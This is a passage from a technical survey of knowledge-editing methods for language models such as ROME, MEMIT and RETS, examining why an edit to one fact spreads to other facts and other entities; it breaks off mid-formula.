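Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, looked at which attributes of a person affect which others. They edited a person's gender, place of birth, citizenship or field of work, with about 280 edits for each pair of attributes. They then asked about a second attribute and ranked every candidate answer by its probability. The model was right if the true answer came first. These are the percentages of right answers on GPT-J:

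| Edited → tested | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender → field of work | 24 | 17 | 2 | 7 |
| Place of birth → field of work | 22 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| Citizenship → field of work | 18 | 20 | 8 | 13 |
| Field of work → citizenship | 28 | 27 | 11 | 20 |

Accuracy on gender hardly changed, and GPT-J got it right every time before the edits and at least 98% of the time after them. Accuracy on field of work fell most. After a gender edit with MEMIT, GPT-J lost 17 of its 24 points, so it lost most of the fields of work it had known. The same kind of edit lowered accuracy by 31 to 33 points in Llama 2, Mistral and Mistral's instruction-tuned version, but by only 6 in the chat version of Llama 2.

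In all of these losses, the model gave a third answer. Every candidate answer was a field of work or a country, so a model could not produce nonsense or answer "female" to a question about someone's job.

Halevy and colleagues interpret the results as signs of strong gender and nationality biases, but accuracy scores alone can't establish that. Accuracy falls by the same amount whether a model wrongly calls a female physicist a nurse, which would be a stereotype, or a geologist, which would not. To show bias, the wrong answers would have to lean towards stereotypes, and the accuracy scores don't show what those answers were.

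The longer texts are better evidence. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits, scoring each flaw from −1 (more present before) to 1 (more present after). The average score was 0.51 for sexism after gender edits and 0.17 for xenophobia after citizenship edits. Part of the increase in sexism comes from how the annotators' guide defines it. Most gender edits changed the subject from a man to a woman, and the guide counts flaws such as dwelling on family life when describing a woman, which could hardly apply to the original text about a man.

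Some edits led the model to describe the subject as something other than a person. After a gender edit to the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow, GPT-J began, "Arthur Leonard Schawlow is a female cat". After an edit that made the mathematician Michel Chasles stateless, the model described him as a legal concept that arose after the Holocaust. A score for the subject's field of work would count either text as just another wrong answer.

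The study's results by demographic group concern people other than the edited person. For an edit that changed someone's citizenship from French to Chinese, for example, Halevy and colleagues measured how much more probability the model gave "China" than "France" for real Chinese citizens. After MEND's citizenship edits to GPT-J, the correct answer's lead fell by 0.22 for East Asian people, 0.10 for Black people and 0.03 for white people. The pattern did not hold for place of birth, where the lead fell by 0.01 for East Asian people, 0.13 for Black people and 0.15 for white people. With MEMIT on the four other models, no racial group's average lead fell by more than 0.03.

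This measure also can't detect when an edit spreads its new object to everybody. It tests only people for whom that object is already correct, so such an edit would raise their scores. That probably explains why MEND's gender edits raised the lead by about 0.9 for every racial group with data. The study's conclusion that gender edits reduced confidence in the genders of Asian and Black people conflicts with its scores by race, which rose for both groups.

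### Questions with several right answers

When a question has several answers, an edit to one can also disturb the others. For example, adding the iPhone 15 to the list of Apple's products should leave the MacBook Air on it. Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, built a benchmark of such additions, 1,962 of them false and 993 true. Each question has about 10 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Half of the wrong answers are "hard", meaning closely related to the new object, and the other half are random. When China is added to the hosts of the Winter Olympics, the hard wrong answers include Japan and Hong Kong, and the random ones include Uruguay and Fiji.

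Before each edit, Ma and colleagues filtered the lists so that every right answer was more probable than every wrong one. They then scored how far the edit disturbed the right answers:

forgetting = 1 − (1 − F) × min(1, C)

F is the share of the original right answers that are less probable after the edit than the most probable wrong answer. The published formula gives more weight to more probable answers, but the weights vary so little that F is close to a plain share. C is the average probability of the right answers after the edit, divided by their average before it. If 3 of 10 right answers fall below a wrong one (F = 0.3) and the average probability halves (C = 0.5), forgetting is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A matching noise score rises when wrong answers become more probable or rank above right ones.

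These are the results for false additions to Llama 2 7B, using the hard wrong answers:

| | Usual locality score | Forgetting | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 94% | 93% | 82% |
| MEMIT | 92% | 94% | 84% |
| Fine-tuning | 68% | 75% | 61% |
| MEND | 47% | 35% | 34% |

The two methods that look safest on the usual score did the most damage to the list, while MEND did the least. But the forgetting score can overstate the damage, because making one answer more probable makes the others less probable. If an edit makes "iPhone 15" an almost certain answer, forgetting approaches 100% even if the model would still list all the other products when asked. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that what a model writes doesn't depend entirely on these probabilities.

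The hard wrong answers became much more probable on average, while the random ones changed far less. Competition can't explain the noise, since it should make the wrong answers less probable too. So the edit raises the probability of its new object and of things related to it, which is one way a third answer can replace the right one.

Some of the damage comes from the editing objective. ROME's search optimizes only for the new object, with no term for keeping the other answers. When Ma and colleagues gave it all the right answers as targets, forgetting fell from 93% to 50%, but noise fell only from 82% to 65%. Their remedy, APP, adds terms that keep right answers ahead of wrong ones, stop right answers from losing probability and stop wrong ones from gaining it. With APP, ROME's forgetting fell to 43% and its noise to 20%, and every edit still succeeded. APP uses the hard wrong answers during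 the edit, which makes the hard test easier, but noise also fell from 52% to 14% with the random wrong answers, which APP does not use.

True additions did less damage than false ones. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, forgetting was 58% for true additions and 87% for false ones. The two sets cover different relations, so truth may not be the only cause of the difference, but the long-text study found the same tendency.

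### A second edit to the same subject

If a footballer changes clubs and takes a new citizenship, the model needs two edits about the same person, and the second should leave the first in place. CounterFact can barely test this because it averages 1.1 facts per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan et al., 2025) therefore introduces S²RKE, a dataset of 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects, with 3 to 13 facts per subject.

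One study compared multiple edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects, using six methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B and repeating each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT) scored markedly lower when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and a method that edits individual neurons showed little difference, but they were less effective to begin with.

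In a further experiment, Duan and colleagues made a series of edits in which the first and last were about either the same subject or different ones. The first edit scored much lower when the last edit was about the same subject, so the later edit was interfering with the earlier one.

They propose that this happens because ROME and MEMIT compute the key from the subject alone. Two edits to one person then have nearly the same key k but need different values, v₁ and v₂. If the edits are made one after the other, the second makes the matrix return v₂ for k, and the first fact survives only to the extent that v₂ happens to preserve it. If both are made in one batch, the matrix cannot return two values for one key. Ignoring the penalty for disturbing other keys, the least-squares fit is their average, (v₁ + v₂)/2, which may express neither fact well.

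When Duan and colleagues made pairs of MEMIT edits to GPT-J, edits that shared a subject had keys with a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. This is consistent with their explanation, but edits that share a subject have similar keys almost by construction, so the result doesn't separate the effect of similar keys from other effects of sharing a subject. A better test would use two different subjects with similar keys.

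In these experiments, the fact that should stay unchanged had just been written by an earlier edit, and it may be more fragile than a fact learned in training. The usual locality test also does not detect the damage. In a pilot with MEMIT on GPT-J, Duan and colleagues kept the total number of edits fixed and raised the number per subject from one to three. Fewer edits succeeded, but the score on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, which are about other subjects, did not change.

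## Changes to facts about other entities

Edits also change facts about people and things other than the edited subject. In the studies of long texts, the affected entities ranged from Jeanne Moreau's teacher to entertainers with no particular connection to any edited subject. An edit may spread through real relationships, changing facts about the teacher because he taught Moreau. Or it may change facts about any entity that the model represents similarly to the edited subject, whether or not the two are related.

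### Two kinds of nearness

A knowledge graph is a network in which each entity is a point and each fact is a link between two points. The distance between two entities is the smallest number of links between them. Jeanne Moreau and Denis d'Inès are one link apart because he taught her. Gazi University and the Turkish Red Crescent are two links apart because both have their headquarters in Ankara.

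Experimenters measure how close two names or statements are in a model by recording the model's internal vector for each and computing the cosine of the angle between the vectors, as in the test of embedding stability. An edit to a weight matrix is likely to affect subjects whose keys resemble the edited key.

The two kinds of nearness often coincide, because people tend to write about related things together, but they can also differ. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to turn every English Wikipedia article into a vector, then listed the articles closest to a given topic. For the herbicide Agent Orange, the sixth closest was "Blood orange". The fruit has nothing to do with chemical warfare, but the names share a word. Conversely, relatives can be close in the graph but have nothing else in common. If Anna, the invented woman from the earlier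 example, is an actress and her half-brother Jan is a dentist, a model may represent Jan much more like other dentists than like Anna.

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts can't separate the two explanations, because the neighbours share the edited subject's old object, which puts them two links from the subject, and their vectors are also similar to the subject's.

### Damage measured against both distances

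Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, compared the two kinds of nearness directly. They took 30,319 facts about 10,571 entities from a large knowledge graph and had GPT-4o turn them into sentences. They then edited GPT-2 XL and measured how the perplexity of the other sentences changed. For a sentence of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

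A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. If an edit raises the perplexity of a true sentence, the model now assigns that sentence a lower probability.

They grouped the sentences by distance from the edit in two ways. One used the knowledge graph. The other used a second graph that links two facts if the similarity of their vectors exceeds a threshold. These are the average changes in perplexity for edits drawn from one densely connected part of the knowledge graph:

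| | Knowledge graph: one link away | Knowledge graph: not connected | Similarity graph: one link away | Similarity graph: not connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 1 edit | 5.8 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, 1 edit | −2.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| MEND, 1 edit | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| ROME, 1 edit | −2.2 | 4.7 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| MEMIT, 200 edits | −0.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

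In every row, the facts nearest to the edit in the similarity graph had worse results than the unconnected ones. In the knowledge graph, the unconnected facts had worse results.

That reversal does not always occur. After a single MEMIT edit, the perplexity of unconnected facts in the knowledge graph fell by 4.1, while that of adjacent facts rose slightly. After one randomly chosen edit with constrained fine-tuning, perplexity rose by 101 for adjacent facts and by only 7 for unconnected ones. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that distance in the knowledge graph has no consistent relationship with damage.

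The evidence that similarity predicts damage is better but still limited. Four of the five rows show results after a single edit. The MEMIT row is more reliable, and the pattern is the same for 200 edits chosen at random. After 50 or more edits, ROME and MEND damaged GPT-2 XL so badly that it repeated words instead of writing sentences, so their results for larger numbers of edits are of little use for identifying which facts are most exposed. The group of unconnected facts may also be small, because Wang and colleagues collected their facts by following links outwards.

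The averages also mix facts about other entities with other facts about the edited subject. Two statements about the same person tend to have similar vectors, so some of the damage near the edit in the similarity graph may be the kind described in the previous section. Wang and colleagues consider this a strength of their approach because they see damage to the same subject as a special case of damage to similar facts, but it is a weakness for studying which other people an edit affects.

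In a further test, they made 100 MEMIT edits in sequence and, after each one, linked the edited entity to the entities it had affected most. As the edits accumulated, the network grew more like the similarity graph and less like the knowledge graph. The resemblance was limited, however, because the damage was spread fairly evenly over the entities, whereas in both the other graphs a few entities have far more links than the rest.

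They also report that only a few facts change significantly after one edit, but this follows almost automatically from their definition of "significant". They count a change as significant if it is more than two standard deviations above the average, and they describe the changes as roughly normally distributed. In any normal distribution, only about 2% of values lie that far above the average, whether the changes are large or tiny.

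### Repairing the worst-affected facts

Wang and colleagues propose Selective Impact Revision (SIR), which makes further edits to undo the damage. After an edit, SIR finds the 5 or 10 facts whose perplexity rose most and uses MEMIT to write the true versions back into the model.

In their introduction, they report that SIR cut the spread by 55%, but their detailed results are weaker. After 200 edits from the dense part of the graph, the perplexity of the most similar facts rose by 1.18 with MEMIT alone, 0.98 with five repairs and 0.95 with ten. After a single edit, it rose by about 0.5 with MEMIT alone, 2.9 with five repairs and 2.1 with ten. The repairs were also edits, so they may have caused damage too.

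SIR can also repair only the facts on its list. In one published example, a fact outside the top five was still wrong after five repairs but correct after ten. To use SIR on a deployed model, somebody would need a reliable list of true facts about everything the edit might affect.

### The same relation or the same subject

*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) showed that similarity in the model also depends on where in the prompt an edit takes effect. ROME takes its key at the last token of the subject's name. In the prompt "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of", that token is part of "Messi" and comes before any mention of language. The edit therefore affects what the model retrieves about Messi whatever the question is.

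After ROME changed Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the model also gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. Liu, Liu and colleagues call this over-generalising. In their opening example, an edit to the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship also gives him a British wife and other British connections. These people are other entities, but the changed facts are still about Reus.

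To find a better place to edit, they repeated causal tracing, this time adding noise to the words that express the relation. The feed-forward and attention outputs at the prompt's last token, where the model has read both the subject and the relation, mattered far more than those at any other token. In GPT-2 XL, restoring one of these last-token outputs raised the probability of the right answer by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 0.06 or less elsewhere. Their method, RETS, therefore takes its key at the last token and edits a later layer, 36 in GPT-2 XL instead of ROME's 18.

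On its own, this change exposes a different set of facts. Prompts about other people's native languages end in the same words as the edited prompt, so their keys at the last token are similar to the edited one. RETS protects them by collecting keys from several prompts about other subjects and adding them to the summary of keys that the edit should avoid disturbing. In the notation used for ROME, the new matrix is

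W′ = W + Λ((C + KKᵀ)⁻¹k)ᵀ

where k is the edited key, K holds the keys for the other subjects, and Λ is rescaled so that W′k still equals the desired value.

The results for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact show the trade-off. Both locality columns use the old-against-new score:

| | Same relation, other subjects | Same subject, other relations | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.6% | 100% | |
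| ROME | 76.0% | 41.1% | 96.4% |
| RETS without protected keys | 35.1% | 86.9% | 67.2% |
| RETS | 68.6% | 78.5% | 71.5% |

ROME barely affected facts about other subjects but damaged the edited subject's other facts. Moving the edit to the last token did less damage to the edited subject's other facts but more to facts about other subjects. Protecting keys recovered most of the loss for other subjects, though RETS still did worse there than ROME. The reversal was stronger in GPT-J, where the score for other subjects fell from 83.7% to 23.7% without protected keys.

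ROME scored 41.1%, meaning that on nearly 60% of these prompts, the edited model assigned the new object a higher probability than the answer it gave before the edit. This result is worse than it looks, because the old-against-new score usually misses damage to a subject's other facts.

RETS has drawbacks besides the damage to other subjects. Its edits held for fewer reworded prompts, and the edited GPT-2 XL wrote less fluently, scoring 577 for fluency compared with 623 after ROME. Averaged over the four main scores, RETS beat ROME by 1.3 points on GPT-2 XL and 1.0 on Llama 2 7B but lost by 1.0 on GPT-J. The experiment is mainly useful as evidence that no single list covers the entities an edit may affect. The same new fact can spread mainly to the subject's other attributes or mainly to other people, depending on which layer and token the method uses.

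### Benchmarks that vary the distance

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniEdit*, built a much larger test from Wikidata, with 311,000 edits in 25 fields from agronomy to political science. Each edit comes with one locality question. The question starts from the edit's subject, relation or object, or from a random entity, and may then follow further links in the graph. One edit places the discovery of the meteorite Alkali in Nevada. Locality questions for it could take these forms (the examples are invented):

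| Starting point | Direct question | With a further link |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What does Alkali weigh? | Who first described the class of meteorite that Alkali belongs to? |
| Relation | Where did people find the Hoba meteorite? | What is the capital of the country where people found it? |
| Object | What is the capital of Nevada? | Who founded the capital of Nevada? |
| Random entity | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | Where was the author of *Middlemarch* born? |

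Extra links did not lower locality, and questions that started from the subject sometimes scored higher with more links. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer question has proportionally less in common with the edit, so the edit interferes with it less. This agrees with the finding that resemblance matters more than distance in the knowledge graph, although here the resemblance is in the wording of the question. Questions that shared both the edit's object and its relation scored lower than those that shared only the object.

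Overall locality scores on Llama 3.1 8B were high, at 98.7% for AlphaEdit, 95.1% for ROME and 93.5% for plain fine-tuning. On CounterFact's questions, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B had scored only 24%. The models and settings differ, but the size of the gap suggests that UniEdit is an easy test of locality. Its edits are true statements, which tended to do less damage in earlier studies, and some of its questions begin from a random entity. Many of the facts are also obscure. Before editing, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 44% on the facts the edits were meant to teach it, so it probably didn't know many of the facts they were meant to leave unchanged either, and a wrong answer still counts as a success if it stays the same after the edit.

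UniEdit also treats every chain that doesn't contain the whole edited triple as a locality question. Facts that an edit only makes more or less likely, such as Anna's native language when the edit changes who her father is, would therefore have to stay the same.

RippleBench measures distance more finely, but for unlearning instead of editing. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Rinberg and colleagues started from 584 topics in an existing test of such knowledge and found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, which gave 352,961 different questions. The result is a curve:

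ripple(x) = average over topics at distance x of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

The ten topics nearest to Influenza B virus include influenza A. Herd immunity ranks between 250th and 500th, and articles beyond the 500th are essentially unrelated, such as one on the database Berkeley DB. Paid workers mostly agreed with this ordering. When shown one very close topic and one distant one, they picked the close one 85% to 97% of the time, but they did no better than chance when both were distant.

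All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct reduced accuracy most on topics close to the targets, but every method also caused some loss on distant topics. The relationship between distance and accuracy loss differed between methods but was nearly identical across models for the same method. Rinberg and colleagues checked this by testing ELM on three more models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and a second method on one of those three. The pattern of damage therefore seems to depend more on the method than on the model, as the comparison of ROME and RETS also suggests.

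Each unlearned model had lost a whole field of knowledge at once, so a topic far from one target could be very close to another. The average question appears about eight times in the data, at different distances from different targets, which flattens the curve and exaggerates the damage at long range. Some of the loss near the targets was also intended. Editing one fact is a much smaller change, so the same method can be used to measure how far its effects spread, but these results can't predict that distance.

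The models lost far more accuracy on the original weapons questions than on new questions about the closest topics. An experimenter who used only the original questions would have greatly overestimated how much knowledge the models had lost.

### Edits at different levels of a hierarchy

An edit near the top of a hierarchy of facts might be expected to disturb other facts more than an edit near the bottom would. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, tested this on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, a much wider range than in the other studies here. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning, with 1 to 10,000 training examples.

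The hierarchy consists of three levels of questions about one concept, not three levels of different entities. For the DNA double helix, a root question is about what it is, an intermediate question is about how it changed molecular biology, and a leaf question is about how it influenced a particular field, such as forensic science. The other three concepts are the Phillips curve in economics, the American Declaration of Independence and general relativity.

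Luo and colleagues conclude that editing tends to spread too far and unlearning not far enough. They write in their introduction that edits over-spread especially from higher levels, but in their results section that over-spreading is worst at lower ones. The study therefore does not clearly support the claim that edits near the top cause the most unintended changes.

The measure is also unsuitable. Luo and colleagues sensibly define over-spreading as the average change in the model's predictions on related questions, but they estimate it as one minus the accuracy on multi-hop questions, which reach the edited fact through an intermediate step. They say elsewhere in the paper that the answers to these questions should reflect the edit. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the edit did not spread far enough, or that the model never knew the answer.

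Their analysis of free-form answers is more relevant to other entities, and it found that over-spreading made up 35% of the failures after editing and 15% after unlearning. The editing percentages add up to 130 across six types of failure, so the categories must overlap. In the published examples, editing the year the double helix was discovered also changed the year for RNA, and editing the date of general relativity changed the date of special relativity. Both pairs are close in the graph and probably in the model too, so they don't help to separate the two kinds of closeness.

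General damage to a model can easily be mistaken for the spread of an edit to related facts. With one training example, the edited Llama 3 8B scored about 63% on unrelated school and university subjects, whichever of the four concepts was edited. With 1,000 intermediate-level examples, it still scored 63% after the edits in biology, history and economics but only 24% after the edit in physics, which is no better than guessing among four options. That model would also fail questions about special relativity, but because of the general damage rather than any relation between special relativity and the edited fact. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 81% after the physics edit with either one example or 1,000. Larger models may therefore be less prone to collapse, but this is little evidence about whether they confine an edit to the right entities.

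### Teachers, spouses and bandmates

None of these five studies reports separate results for social links such as teacher, spouse or bandmate. The knowledge graph that Wang and colleagues used has 269 types of relation, and UniEdit draws on about 2,400, so both may include social links, but their published averages combine all the relations. RippleBench covers biology and related subjects, and KnowledgeSmith has only four concepts. RETS was tested on people who share a relation with the subject, such as having a native language, not on people the subject knew. The best evidence on social links is still the essays that Rosati and colleagues collected in 2024, but those don't separate the kinds of link either.

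A direct test would need four groups of protected facts for each edit. For an edit to Jeanne Moreau's birthplace, they could be about these people:

| | Similar to her in the model | Dissimilar in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to her | An actor who taught her | A relative in another profession |
| Not linked to her | A French actor of the same period whom she never met | A stranger from another country and profession |

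If the edit spreads through real relationships, her teacher's nationality should change more often than that of an equally similar actor she never met. If it spreads through similarity, the two should change about equally often, and the relative's nationality should change almost as rarely as the stranger's. The unedited model would need to have learned the facts about all four people about equally well, since weakly learned facts may be easier to change.

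The results so far suggest that similarity explains the damage better than links in the knowledge graph do. Damage followed similarity more consistently, and edits have changed facts about entertainers with no particular link to any edited subject. The case of Denis d'Inès fits both explanations, because he taught Moreau and was also a French actor. An edit to her birthplace might therefore change his for either reason.

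## Why an edit reaches facts it was not aimed at

Similarity inside the model matters because the model uses the same weight matrix for every subject. ROME changes this matrix, W, so that one key, kₑ, returns a new value, but all other keys pass through the changed matrix too. The formula for the edit shows exactly how far each of the other keys' values moves.

### How far another value moves

Let r = vₑ − Wkₑ be the intended change to the edited subject's value. ROME's new matrix is W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = r / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ). Multiplying both matrices by some other key k and subtracting gives

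W′k − Wk = r × (kₑᵀC⁻¹k) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The fraction is the overlap of k with the edited key. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key whose value doesn't move. The movement is always along r, which helps explain why errors tend to match the edit. If r makes the model answer "Poland" for Jeanne Moreau, an overlap of 0.3 moves another actor's value 30% as far in the same direction.

Suppose keys have two numbers, with kₑ = (1, 1) and k = (1, 0). If C is the identity matrix, ordinary keys vary equally in both directions, and the overlap is 1/2 = 0.5. If the first direction instead has a variance of 4, C⁻¹ divides its contribution by 4. The numerator becomes 0.25, the denominator becomes 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the overlap falls to 0.2.

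Sharing a common direction matters less because ROME changes W mostly along the rarer direction and only a little along directions that ordinary keys use heavily. Keys that share the rarer direction are therefore affected more, and the overlap of (0, 1) rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The factor C⁻¹ shifts the damage towards keys that resemble the edited one in unusual ways.

Fine-tuning lacks this correction. One gradient descent step on W changes another key's value in proportion to the plain dot product kₑᵀk, so a common direction shared by the two keys contributes fully to the change. This may be one reason plain fine-tuning does so much damage to facts about other subjects.

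MEMIT keeps the correction and adds its penalty λ. For one edit at one layer, the denominator becomes λ + kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ. A larger λ reduces the change in other values, but it weakens the edit in the same proportion, so it can't make a single edit more selective.

A shifted value doesn't always change the model's answer. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a simplified model with one attention layer between the edit and the output, the old answer remains if the shift is smaller than that answer's lead over the new object. An overlap that would change the answer for a weakly learned fact may therefore not change it for a strongly learned one.

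### Overlap in real models

An edit leaves every other value unchanged only if all other keys have an overlap of exactly 0 with the edited one. In a space with n dimensions, at most n keys can have zero overlap with one another. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 dimensions, and Wikipedia has far more subjects than that. Neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, which is called superposition.

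In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the overlaps between 128 facts from CounterFact in 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 13B. Every layer of every model had some overlap. Most values were close to 0, but a few were much larger. Larger models had more values near 0, and later layers had more overlap than earlier ones.

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models store facts with less interference. They measure this with kurtosis, which rises when a distribution has a sharper peak or more extreme values. A model with high kurtosis can therefore still have a few pairs of subjects that are very close, and these are the pairs in which editing one subject is most likely to change facts about the other.

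Their own examples show this. These are some of the overlaps in the first layer of GPT-J:

| Pair of subjects | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky | 1.00 |
| Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1 | 1.00 |
| Windows 2000 and Honda S2000 | 0.13 |

Spelling explains the high values better than close relationships between the facts, which is the explanation Hu and colleagues give. GPT-J runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, so in the first layer the feed-forward part receives only the current token. Two names that end in the same token therefore have identical keys in that layer, whatever comes before. This also explains why the values in the list drop straight from 1.00 to 0.13.

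They add that an edit giving Mayakovsky French as his native language would do the same to Bukovsky. That follows from the formula for editing the first layer. But they don't report making the edit, and the standard methods edit later layers of GPT-J.

Yan and colleagues found overlap between keys that doesn't depend on a shared name. They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for places where Llama 2's key was close to that of a CounterFact subject, leaving out text that contained the subject's own tokens. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe". For the BMW Z3, it was a passage about a rally that ended in "Toyota Celica". These matches make sense, since the model has to predict similar words after either name.

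The size of the resulting damage is harder to judge. Yan and colleagues report kₑᵀC⁻¹k without dividing by kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ, so we can't tell from their scores of several thousand what fraction of an edit to Jordan would reach Kobe Bryant. They also picked the closest matches from a very large collection, so a typical pair of subjects would be much further apart.

After n edits, the value of an unrelated key has moved by the sum of n terms, each an overlap multiplied by that edit's r. If the terms point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the sum grows roughly with the square root of n. Hu and colleagues write that the interference grows linearly, which would require all the terms to point the same way. When they made repeated ROME edits to GPT-J, its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it could no longer recall them.

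### Why the subject's other facts move most

As the edit to Messi's native language showed, the key at the end of a name is the same whatever the prompt goes on to ask. An edit to Jeanne Moreau's birthplace therefore changes the value that the model uses for other questions about her by almost the full amount of r. ("Almost" because ROME averages its key over several openings.)

*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) measured the distances between keys in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. With prompts such as "John Smith's father is", the keys for different relations of the same person were 0.0 apart. With prompts such as "The name of the father of John Smith is", where the relation comes before the name, they were 10.5 apart on average. Keys for different people were about 26 apart with either wording.

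A further experiment used MEMIT to write 100 facts in a single batch. Between 27% and 38% of the edits succeeded, depending on the model, when all 100 were about John Smith, compared with at least 99% when each was about a different person. Fine-tuning showed no consistent difference between the two cases.

The experiments by Duan and colleagues did not establish whether similar keys were the cause. Dong and colleagues kept the subject the same and changed only the wording, and more edits succeeded when the keys were further apart. Wording might affect success in other ways, but this is good evidence that the keys themselves matter.

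The remedy, MEMIT-Merge, searches for one value that expresses all the new facts about a subject. It raised the success rate for 100 edited facts about John Smith to between 51% and 71%. One value can evidently carry many facts if the search takes them into account. The search in an ordinary edit has no term for the subject's other facts.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) similarly argues for protecting such facts explicitly because they share parameters with the edited fact. When an edit changes the president of the United States, the paper's method adds the country's capital, currency and language to the facts that the edit must preserve.

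Training a model only on invented facts makes it easier to see which facts change together. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) did this with a model of 31 million parameters. In one version, two attributes of each subject always matched. A ROME edit to the first attribute always succeeded, and in 90% of cases the second changed with it. In another version, the facts had the form "Mary works at Acme, Acme is in Springfield, Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer almost never changed where she lived, although her employer entirely determined it.

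The two versions differ in more than one respect, so comparing them doesn't isolate a cause. Still, they show that a dependence between two facts in the training data isn't enough to make an edit to one change the other. How the model stores the two facts seems to matter more. The nested model could learn only two-thirds as many subjects as the simplest model, which suggests that it memorised people's homes separately instead of deriving them.

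### Do relatives with the same surname share a key?

Relatives often share a surname, and editing methods take the key at the last token of the name. An edit to a father could therefore change facts about his daughter just because their names end the same way. This hypothesis appears to be untested.

The overlaps in GPT-J's first layer support this idea, since names with the same ending had identical keys there. But in the layers that people usually edit, attention has already added information from the first name. In Llama 2, Yan and colleagues found that rephrasing a subject's name generally reduced its key's similarity to the original from 1.0 to less than 0.4. One rephrasing, "Republic of Slovenia", ends in the original word. If adding words before a name can change its key that much, a different first name might too, although the study doesn't report results for rephrasings of this kind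 separately.

The best-known examples don't show whether a shared surname spreads an edit. Jeanne Moreau and Denis d'Inès have different surnames, as do Paul Guimard and Benoîte Groult. Ramon Magsaysay Jr. shares his father's whole name, but the key for "Ramon Magsaysay Jr." comes from the end of "Jr." rather than the surname.

To test whether a shared surname spreads an edit, an experimenter could edit a fact about one member of a family, then compare how often facts change for relatives with the same surname, relatives with a different one, and unrelated people with the same surname. If the surname is responsible, facts about the unrelated people should change about as often as facts about the relatives who share it. Iofinova and Alistarh's artificial world would allow a cleaner test, because each subject's name has two tokens drawn from separate sets, so an experimenter could give many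 subjects the same second token and nothing else in common.

### When the text names the edited subject

Through key overlap, an edit can affect another entity as soon as the model processes that entity's name. It can also affect the entity later, when the text mentions the edited subject.

Standard edits depend heavily on the subject's name. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 places it there when the prompt contains "Eiffel Tower", but a prompt about Rome without the name leads to the Colosseum instead. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, the answer is still French when the prompt identifies her only by one of her films. These results come from a few hand-written prompts, but they fit the formula, because a prompt without the name doesn't produce a key close to the edited one.

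Once the edited subject's name is in the text, its vector contains the edited content, and attention can carry that content to any later token. An essay about Denis d'Inès that mentions his pupil Jeanne Moreau would make the Polish birthplace available to the rest of the essay. Tests on CounterFact+ had already shown that mentioning the edit first makes the damage much worse. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*.

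One experiment used ROME to edit GPT-J and tested it on prompts such as "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". For each prompt, the edited model's internal outputs were copied, six layers at a time, into the unedited model. The full edit had lowered the probability of the right answer by 5.26 percentage points. Copying feed-forward outputs near the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and copying attention outputs from later layers, at the last token, lowered it by up to 3.74. The two effects overlap because the attention layers pass on what the edited feed-forward layer produced.

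Each attention layer has several heads, and each head gives its own weight to each earlier token. The more a single head increased its weight on the last token of the edited subject's name, the more probable the new object tended to be (a correlation of 0.55 for the head with the largest increase). The total increase across heads predicted errors less well (0.43).

Correlations alone can't show that attention causes the errors, so Wang and colleagues also ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. This left the edited value in place but gave it less weight, and the probability of the new object fell by 54% in one kind of test and by 90% in the other.

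Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for the new value:

penalty = γ × Σ KL(attention before ‖ attention after)

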